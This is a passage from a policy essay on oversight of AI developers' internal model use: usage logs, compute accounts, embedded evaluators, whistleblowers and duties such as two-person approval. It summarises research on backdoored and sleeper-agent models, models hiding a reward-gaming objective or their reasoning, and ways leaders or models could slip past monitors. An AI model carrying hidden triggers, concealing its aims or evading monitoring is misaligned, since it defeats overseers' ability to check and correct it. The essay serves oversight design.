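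Both accounts give reason to doubt how much a board knows. If Toner is right, the directors had no warning of a product that millions of people were about to use, and they would have been even less likely to hear about an internal model. If the review is right, the directors and the chief executive no longer trusted each other, and a board that depends on its chief executive for information can't do much without that trust.

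The crisis also showed that using a formal power can put the company at risk. Nobody doubted that the board could dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. If the board had insisted on its decision, it could have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff. In the formula, P(obeyed) fell sharply after the board acted. Later directors will remember this, so P(used) has probably fallen as well.

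The episode may exaggerate the problem, since dismissing a popular chief executive is the most drastic thing a board can do. Kolter's committee delayed two models without an employee revolt. The 2023 board also published almost no evidence for its accusation, so employees had to choose between a vague statement and a leader they knew. If the board had had records of specific misconduct, it might have persuaded enough of them to stay. Better information could therefore have helped the board get employees to accept its decision, as well as helping it detect misconduct.

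### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in general terms in a 1997 paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information. For example, a patient has formal authority over an operation but usually does what the surgeon recommends.

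Their model has a boss with formal authority and a subordinate who may know more. Each can work to find out which of several projects are good. At least one project is disastrous, so picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. With probability *E*, the boss becomes informed and chooses their preferred project. With probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, only the subordinate is informed and proposes a project. The boss willingly approves it as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better for the boss than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

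Suppose a board informs itself about 10 percent of the decisions on how a developer uses its models, and the leadership is informed about 90 percent. The directors follow their own preferences in that 10 percent. The leadership gets its way in 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), where the directors could overrule it but have no particular reason to. In the remaining 9 percent, nothing happens.

The model explains why sensible directors approve so much. A board that rejected everything it didn't fully understand would bring the company to a halt. Aghion and Tirole also found that some delegation helps, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way. Real authority moves to subordinates as a boss has more to supervise, and an AI developer that trains many models and runs thousands of agents needs a lot of supervision.

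The model overstates the board's ability to check private use and secret deployment. In the model, the subordinate can't start a project without proposing it, so the boss at least knows that it exists. But an executive who can open a session with an unreleased AI system doesn't have to propose anything. Capability hoarding fits the model better. The leadership might propose a delay for safety reasons, and directors with no test results of their own would probably accept it.

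Changing who chooses the directors has a limited effect on these numbers. If a government replaced the whole board with people who cared only about the public, but the new directors were informed about the same 10 percent of decisions, the leadership would still get its way in 81 percent. More committed directors might work harder and inform themselves about more decisions. If they reached half, the leadership's share would fall to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. But they could reach half only if the company kept records of how its leaders use its models and let the directors see them.

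## What monitoring would have to see

A director, a trustee or a government official could see most of what leaders do with their models from four records: a register of models, usage logs, accounts of computing power and training histories. A developer needs some version of each anyway, for security, billing or debugging. But the leadership controls these records and can decide what goes into them.

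### Four records

| Record | Who probably holds it now | Who could read it | How leaders could be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of internal models and who can reach them | Security team | An outside evaluator with a live copy | A blanket permission for executives, or a version that nobody entered |
| Usage logs | The team that runs the models internally | An evaluator, with extra safeguards for the content of sessions | An exception for confidential work, or use through an assistant's account |
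| Accounts of computing power | Finance and infrastructure teams, and any cloud provider | An auditor, who could also ask the cloud provider | A reserve that the chief executive hands out without explanation |
| Training data and run histories | Training teams | Technical auditors on company premises | A last round of training outside the usual system |

Developers don't publish how they organise this work, so the second column is a guess.

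*The register* needs a line for every version of a model that anyone can run, including half-trained versions and those that don't refuse requests. Each line should name the people and software that can reach the version and whoever approved their access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list similar records that outside evaluators could use to check whether AI agents can reach things they shouldn't, such as permission settings and the history of changes to them. The same history would show if an executive gained access on a Friday to a version that doesn't refuse requests and gave it up on the Monday.

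A monitor should pick programs that are running on the company's servers and look for them in the register. A model that is running but unlisted may be a secret deployment. A monitor who started from the register would miss it, just as an auditor who starts from a warehouse's stock list can find that listed goods are missing but will overlook goods that nobody listed.

*Usage logs* should record who used which version, when, for how long and what they asked. To stop executives from switching the logs off, the company can do the logging in the software that every request must pass through, and immediately send a copy to the monitor. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that if anyone later deletes or rewrites an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The fingerprints can't reveal a session that was never logged.

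*Accounts of computing power* can reveal such a session, because a model can't run without chips. The monitor adds up the computing power recorded in the logs and training records and compares the total with what the hardware delivered. If a company has a million chips and a hidden training run uses 50,000 of them, the missing 5 percent would be hard to explain away. But 2,000 copies of a model planning a political campaign, each using a whole chip, would take up only 0.2 percent, which is too little to detect if the accounts balance only to within 1 percent. Computing accounts are therefore much better at exposing capability hoarding than private use. They are also more useful where a developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider keeps its own meter and doesn't work for the developer's chief executive.

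*Training data and run histories* matter most for detecting secret loyalties. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Charnock and colleagues note that some bad behaviour grows during training and then stops being visible, so the released version can look clean. The run history should therefore include saved versions from throughout training, the data and scoring rules behind each, and the name of whoever changed them.

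The names of people who added training data matter because reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal tampering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of several sizes. If 250 of these documents are among a billion, a reader who picks 1,000 at random has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding one. Monitors would do far better to start with a list of everyone who added data in the last month of training.

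### What a sample of the logs would find

A monitor can't read every session by hand. Suppose a fraction *f* of all sessions are covert and the monitor reads *n* sessions at random, recognising covert use whenever it appears. The chance of finding at least one covert session is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Covert share of sessions | 1,000 read | 10,000 read | 100,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
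| 0.01 percent | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.001 percent | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Any share, but outside the logs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top left figure is close to useful. In the earlier example of a veto over internal deployment, a secret deployment could occur, and the holder needed about a 66 percent chance of finding out in time for an even chance of stopping it. If 0.1 percent of sessions were covert use, reading about 1,100 sessions would give that 66 percent chance, provided the monitor read them before the damage was done.

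A careful leader would be nearer the third row. If a company's staff and software agents run 10 million sessions a month, 0.001 percent is 100 sessions, enough to plan a Senate campaign. Reading a hundred times as many sessions would compensate for that small share, but no amount of reading would solve the problem in the last row. Making the logs complete therefore deserves more spending than reading more of them. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal AI agents.

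The register can also make sampling more effective. Suppose the company's 40 most senior people account for 20,000 of the 10 million sessions, including all 100 covert ones. A monitor who reads 1,000 of those 20,000 has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one covert session, compared with 1 percent if the 1,000 were drawn from the whole company. This works only if the log identifies the real user, because sessions an executive runs from an engineer's account would otherwise be missing from the 20,000.

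AI can also read all the logs. Charnock and colleagues describe running models over large numbers of transcripts while people check a smaller sample. Sample size then hardly matters, but the model still has to recognise misuse. Advice on winning over voters in Ohio looks much the same whether it is for a novel, a lobbying plan or a secret campaign. If the model recognises half of the covert sessions, the 63 percent in the table falls to 39 percent. The monitor should also avoid using the developer's own model, since a model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive might overlook the chief executive's sessions.

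### When the prospect of detection deters

A monitor doesn't have to catch everyone. In the standard economic account of crime, a person who cares only about the expected result will hold back if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. A leader who could make $50 million by trading on a model's analysis, and would lose $200 million if caught, should hold back once *p* is above 25 percent. If the most the leader can lose is $1 million, even certain detection isn't enough.

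The condition breaks down when the gain is power over whoever imposes the penalty. Let *s* be the chance that the leader can block the punishment by the time anyone discovers the plan. The condition becomes

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *F* > *G*

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *F* is 500 and *G* is 100, in any unit. If the leader can't block punishment, the expected penalty is 300, more than *G*, and the leader holds back. If helping a candidate into office gives the leader a 90 percent chance of escaping punishment, the expected penalty falls to 30, below *G*. If *s* reaches 1, no penalty is large enough to deter the leader, and better detection after the event doesn't help.

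A designer can respond by making detection earlier, since a plan exposed before election day may fail and leave the leader with no friend in office. Having several bodies that can punish also helps. If the leader has an independent 90 percent chance of blocking each of five bodies, the chance of blocking them all is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The expected penalty rises to about 123, which is just enough. The chances won't be fully independent, because a president can put pressure on several federal agencies at once. State attorneys general, courts and foreign regulators are harder to capture all at once.

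### Can an audit find a secret loyalty?

An auditor can see misuse directly in a log of private use. To detect a secret loyalty, the auditor has to examine a model and its history and infer what somebody put into the model. The best-known test of whether auditors can do this is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic.

Researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated systems that developers use to rate answers in training, even where this made its answers worse. It had learned from invented documents, for example, that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so it put chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams that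 had its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and didn't find it. Most third-party auditors are in the fourth team's position, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out in an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, and they could search the documents that had shaped the model. A leader planting a loyalty would try to remove such documents, and the auditors would then need a run history that the leader couldn't edit.

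*AuditBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses AI agents to audit models with planted behaviours. The agents did best with tools that only question the model, when a second AI generated a wide variety of questions for them. They did less well with tools that look inside the model, partly because they sometimes failed to make good use of a tool that pointed to the right answer. Auditors without access to a model's weights may therefore be more capable than the 2025 result suggests. But *AuditBench* compares ways of questioning and inspecting a model, and training records are a different kind of evidence.

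Questioning a model may fail to reveal a hidden loyalty, even if the questions improve. Dillingham and colleagues recall a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. An auditor who never mentions 2024 will see only good code. Simple attempts to train the trigger away made the models hide their reasoning instead. A loyalty that acts only when a particular person's interests are at stake could be just as hard to trigger by chance, although an auditor can try the names of the company's leaders.

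Who the auditor works for also matters. Dillingham and colleagues argue that federal agencies have strong reason to check whether a model favours its developer, but little reason to check whether it favours the president. They want Congress to set up its own technical team. The same reasoning counts against relying on auditors whom the chief executive hires and can dismiss.

### Evaluators inside the companies

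Outsiders have begun to get the kind of access needed to check these records. In what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Evaluators can check each source against the others, since an engineer in an interview may mention a model missing from the documents. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents.

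In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had committed his company to hosting them. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a first phase with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Transluce. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the assessment. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

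This covers a good part of the training record, and no law forced OpenAI to provide it. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme for those reasons but objected that it fell short of what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes some of the limits. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

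Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential. By early December, Apollo was using that right. It said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

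For misuse by leaders, though, what evaluators test for matters more than their access. Apollo is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that the chief executive has made secretly loyal might pass, because it is doing what the most senior person at the developer intends. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess the same risks, which leaves a similar gap. If an executive's sessions are hidden from those employees, evaluators won't see them either.

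### What developers have to report now

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that three American states have passed on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to a California Legislature analysis, it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

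The definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly everything discussed here. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains that it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to very large property damage. An executive who used a model to win an election, blackmail a regulator or make a fortune on the stock market would injure nobody. A secret loyalty might count if it could plausibly lead to mass violence, but the leadership would have to write the risk assessment.

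The summaries are also confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to a bill digest on Plural Policy. A California Assembly committee analysis lists late amendments that narrowed the bill's treatment of internal use and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company as valuable as OpenAI, a $1 million fine adds almost nothing to the left side of the deterrence condition.

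New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Somebody must first recognise an event as an incident, though, and a campaign that a chief executive is planning is not an accident that anyone would report.

Illinois went further on verification. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. But the auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own published framework, so the audit may miss a private use that neither covers.

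The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires independent external evaluators in many cases. Its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which comes closer to covering an executive's secret political campaign than the California definition does. But the main report to the EU's AI Office is due when a developer puts a model on the European market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, demand documents and run its own evaluations, though officials have to know what to ask for before they can use those powers.

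Neither the three state laws nor the European code gives outsiders ongoing access to a register, usage logs or records of computing power. The laws and the code rely mainly on what the developer writes about itself.

### Inspectors in other industries

The US government has long placed monitors inside companies it doesn't run. Their record is mixed, and several of the failures involved managers who withheld information.

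Agreements with foreign investors are the closest parallel to a golden share. The law keeps them confidential, as *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* notes, so outsiders can rarely judge how well the monitoring under them works. The largest published penalty was against T-Mobile, which signed such an agreement when it merged with Sprint. In 2024 the government announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and for failing to report some of the incidents promptly. The monitors had depended on the company to report the incidents, and its delay held up the government's investigation.

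Nuclear plants have resident inspectors, who work at the site every day. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid staff from announcing their arrival. Across the country, they report several hundred findings a year, nearly all of low safety significance. But they missed one of the most serious defects in the industry's history. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. About a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the pressure. The plant's owner later paid $28 million in a settlement with prosecutors and accepted that employees had made false statements to the regulator about their own inspections.

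Large American banks have resident examiners too. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have wanted. In 2017 the examiners' agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own work and found that its staff knew in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. They had raised the complaints with a senior executive but had not followed up properly. The scandal broke years later, so in terms of the four questions for a veto, the information arrived in time but the holder didn't use it.

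These failures are famous, so they are not a fair sample of inspections. When a plant fixes a valve because an inspector is due, the repair rarely gets public attention. But an inspector at a reactor has an easier job than an evaluator at an AI developer would have, because a reactor stays in place and corrodes over years. A leader can begin and finish a private project on the company's servers between two visits, so an evaluator would need records that remain complete after the project ends.

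### Employees who speak up

Employees can find what the records leave out, because a leader usually needs some of them to help. If *k* people know about a project and each has a separate chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each person who knows about the misuse independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 14 percent with three people, 64 percent with 20 and 95 percent with 60. A leader can lower the chance of a report by telling fewer people and by using AI systems for work that engineers used to do. Fear also lowers it by making each person less likely to report. If each person's chance of reporting drops from 5 to 2 percent, the chance of a report from a group of 20 falls from 64 to 33 percent.

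This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 matters for monitoring, although none of them is known to have accused a leader of misusing a model. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter about their dismissals on 8 October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

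The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

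Later in the month, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) retold a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI reportedly regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

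Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about disappearing messages, and the three may have broken them. In their letter, the researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, which could be true whichever account is right. An engineer who has noticed something odd about an executive's sessions may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator.

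The new assessments would be a poor channel for a report about the chief executive, though their terms may be reasonable for checking technical claims. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

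The law only partly protects employees who report this kind of misuse. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law to the authorities or inside the company. It does not cover reports to an independent evaluator such as METR, which is not an authority, and the late amendments removed protection for contractors, according to the Assembly analysis. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, but using an unreleased model to plan a campaign may not be illegal. An employee could therefore see a leader gaining power in a way that a veto does not cover and have nobody to tell who was clearly safe to report to.

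### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have good reason to resist monitoring on this scale, because their methods are worth billions of dollars and an evaluator who spends months inside one company could take those methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company-managed devices, screening whatever leaves the building, and temporarily barring former evaluators from joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

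The four records also differ in how commercially sensitive they are. Training data and run histories would show a competitor how a company builds its models. The register and the computing accounts consist mostly of names, dates and quantities. A rival might infer from them when the next model is due, but not how to build it. A developer therefore can't easily justify withholding the register from a monitor by saying it needs to protect its algorithms.

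Security is a harder objection to dismiss, because each additional reader is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or whose password it could steal. Logs from model versions that don't refuse requests might also contain working instructions for an attack. Charnock and colleagues answer that having evaluators work on the developer's premises is safer than the usual alternative of giving them access over the internet. Patent lawyers already inspect the source code of their clients' rivals on locked-down computers from which they can't take copies. Some risk remains, and it has to be weighed against the risk that only the leadership knows what the developer's models are doing.

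A monitor's notes can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

Employees ask models about medical problems, quarrels with their managers and whether to look for another job, and a full log of these conversations could itself be used to control them. To protect their privacy, the monitor can begin with who used which version and for how long, and open the content only with a specific reason and a second person's approval. Monitoring could be stricter for people who use the most capable unreleased models or versions without refusals, and strictest for the leadership, who have the most opportunity for misuse. Because there are few leaders,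 the strictest monitoring would affect very few private conversations.

Executives will sometimes have a good claim to confidentiality, for instance when they use a model to prepare for a lawsuit. The company can still log the session and seal its content. An independent lawyer, whom the executive doesn't choose, could read the sealed content and decide whether it is legal advice. Even if the content stayed sealed, the monitor would see that the session took place, how long it lasted and how much computing power it used.

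## What duties would have to be placed on the developer

A monitor with complete records could show that a company had kept its best model to itself for nine months, but the finding would change little because no rule forbids doing so. Monitors need a standard to check the records against, and for hoarding and concealment that standard has to be a rule stating what the developer must do.

### Why doing nothing can breach a duty

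A developer can breach a duty by doing nothing, whereas a veto holder can act only when there is something to refuse. For example, if the developer must report every model above a certain strength by the 15th of each month, missing the deadline breaks the rule. The missing report is reason enough for the regulator to start asking questions, even without evidence that the leadership has misused a model.

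Leaders who want to hide a model will omit it from their report, but the duty to report still helps because somebody has to sign. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives of listed companies certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years. An executive who is willing to use an unreported model might hesitate to sign a statement that no such model exists, and a lawyer might hesitate to draft it.

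A duty requires more enforcement than a veto because somebody must define it, verify compliance, and punish breaches. Suppose, for illustration, that the definition covers a given case of hoarding with a probability of 0.9, the verifier notices it with a probability of 0.5, and a meaningful penalty follows with a probability of 0.6. The chance that the breach has consequences is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. That is low, but still better than a typical ownership veto, which does nothing against hoarding.

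Defining each duty needs the most care, because a duty to "share capabilities responsibly" is nearly impossible to breach. A usable duty specifies the event that triggers it, the person who has to act, the recipient and the deadline. Five duties come up repeatedly in discussions of AI developers, and some meet this standard much more easily than others.

### Two approvals before anyone removes a safeguard

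Under this duty, two people would have to approve in writing before anyone could obtain a version of a model with its refusals removed, switch off logging or change a model's standing instructions. The person asking must not be able to dismiss both approvers.

This duty is aimed mainly at private use. The chief executive who wanted to win a Senate race got a helpful-only model and unlogged sessions just by instructing employees. Under this duty, the executive would have to get past two people first. The duty could also make secret loyalties harder to plant if it covered changes to the data and scoring rules used in the last stage of training.

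A breach would appear in the register as a version with one signature or none. Better still, the software could enforce the rule by blocking new instructions that lack two digital signatures. xAI said the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt broke company policy, so the policy did not prevent the change. A software block might have prevented it.

The second approver is useful only if they decide independently. If each of two approvers would approve an improper request from the chief executive 40 percent of the time, and their decisions are independent, both will approve it 16 percent of the time. If both owe their careers to the chief executive and reason alike, both will approve it close to 40 percent of the time.

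If every session required approval, approval would become as much of a formality as a veto over every use. For ordinary staff, approving a named project for 30 days would be more workable. Only members of the leadership would need approval for each session.

### Disclosure by a deadline

A disclosure duty would require the company to tell a regulator about a new internal model within, say, 14 days. The company would have to report the model's test results, who has access to it, what they use it for and what share of computing power it takes up. This duty addresses hoarding and secret deployment, since both depend on outsiders not knowing what the company has.

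The deadline matters because models improve quickly. At the pace METR estimated, the time horizon of a company's internal models could grow by a factor of about 1.8 between one quarterly report and the next. Over 14 days, it could grow by a factor of about 1.1. The quarterly summary that California's SB 53 normally requires is therefore slow for this purpose, even if it is accurate.

A late report is obvious, but to find an omission somebody has to compare the report with the register or the computing accounts. A public release can also expose an old omission, because the training history will show how long the model existed before the release.

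Leaders are most likely to evade the duty by putting off the test that would show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They can do this if the deadline runs from when the company learns that the threshold has been crossed. The deadline should run from an event they can't avoid, such as a training run reaching a fixed amount of computing power, and the test should be compulsory.

Disclosure is also risky. A rival that learns it is nine months behind may cut corners to catch up, and a foreign intelligence service could use the disclosure to choose which company to steal from. These are good reasons to send the details to a regulator and publish only a summary. But a confidential report protects the public only if the official who reads it wants to act, and an official who learns of an extraordinary model may want to use it instead.

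### Access for several independent parties

The Forethought report recommended sharing capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has the strongest AI to itself. A law could require the company to let a federal agency, a state regulator and a few universities or safety organisations use a model once it has been in internal use for 60 days. In the earlier example of a model finished in January and never released, these outsiders would have been able to use it by spring.

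This duty is the easiest on the list to verify, because the people who benefit from it will also notice a breach. For example, a university that was promised access on 1 April will complain if it doesn't have it on 2 April.

The developer could breach its duty more subtly by giving the outsiders worse access than its leadership has. They might get a version that refuses more requests, or so little computing power that they can run ten copies while the developer runs ten thousand. An evaluator could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights and run the same tests on both. The duty could also set the outsiders' computing power as a percentage of the developer's internal use.

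Each extra party with access is another way for a dangerous model to leak. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos within weeks of its announcement, so this is a practical worry. Supervised access on the developer's own computers would reduce the danger, but it would also let the developer see what the outsiders are asking. Whoever chooses the parties also gains power. If a president's appointees pick all of them, the president's friends may end up with the strongest AI, which would replace one concentration of power with another.

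### A wait before a stronger model helps to build the next

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic is starting with a shorter wait of its own, 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier".

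A simple calculation shows how much time this buys. Let *s* be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, research continues at the old speed, so the wait delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, *s* is 1.5 and the delay is a third of the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then delay its research by about 5 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 30. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The wait therefore slows the loop only moderately. It also gives evaluators some weeks to examine a model before it has influenced its successor, which matters if somebody has given the model a secret loyalty that it could pass on.

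Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is voluntary, and the company can end it at any time.

Usage logs would show a breach if they recorded researchers using the new model too early. It would be harder to decide what counts as research on future models. An engineer who uses the model to fix a slow data pipeline helps develop the next model without doing anything that looks like AI research. The clearest rule would deny the research and engineering departments any access during the wait except for safety testing, but leaders could then be tempted to define safety testing too broadly. A company could also avoid the rule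 by training a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. The law would therefore have to define capability gains relative to the last model that was subject to a full wait.

A waiting period doesn't prevent private use. Very few people would have access to the new model during the 90 days, and an executive could use it for campaign advice the whole time.

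### Models that refuse their own maker

Safeguards that depend on people fail if those people give in, so some proposals put a safeguard in the model. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, "even if the request comes from Anthropic." The reasoning is close to Forethought's. Seizing power used to require the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to provide a similar check.

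This duty would require every developer to train its models to refuse to help its own leaders misuse them, and to show that these refusals work. The refusals could address private use and secret deployment as they happen, without waiting for a monitor. They could also make a secretly loyal model harder to build, because an AI workforce would refuse to help.

At present, Anthropic is the main judge of whether its own models would refuse a request from Anthropic. Anyone can read the constitution, and anyone with an account can test the public models by describing a plot and seeing whether they help. But the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An outsider can't tell whether the version the chief executive uses refuses anything. An evaluator with the register could identify the versions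 the leadership uses and test them with requests that appear to come from the chief executive. To rule out a trained exception for one person, the evaluator would also need the training history.

A model that refuses to help with misuse can still fail to recognize it. Under the constitution, legitimacy depends on whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether the actor is open about it. Helping a candidate write better speeches easily passes the first two tests, and a model that sees only the speeches can't know that the help is secret. An executive can also divide a plan into pieces that look harmless separately.

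A model can also make the opposite error and refuse a lawful order because it looks like a plot. For example, a company's AI might refuse to help a board that has good reason to dismiss a chief executive quickly and in confidence. Anthropic tries to limit the damage from such errors by asking Claude to object openly and not to deceive or sabotage. I think that is the right choice, but a determined leader can respond to an open objection by using a helpful-only model, so this duty needs to be paired with the two-approval rule.

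### What the government did in June 2026 without shares

In June 2026, the US government took one developer's models off the market and restricted the release of another's, without owning a stake in either company.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

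According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the export controls were triggered by a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), however, a senior official blamed the way the company had reacted to the government's concerns.

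The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Lawfare explained that such letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. This letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

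Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these were enough. The regulation covers certain countries, while the order covered all foreigners except lawful residents. For foreigners already in the United States, the rules apply when somebody "releases" technology to them, typically by giving them source code. A person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training on the answers. But the same rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

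On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent the Commerce Secretary twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice process that the law requires, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order.

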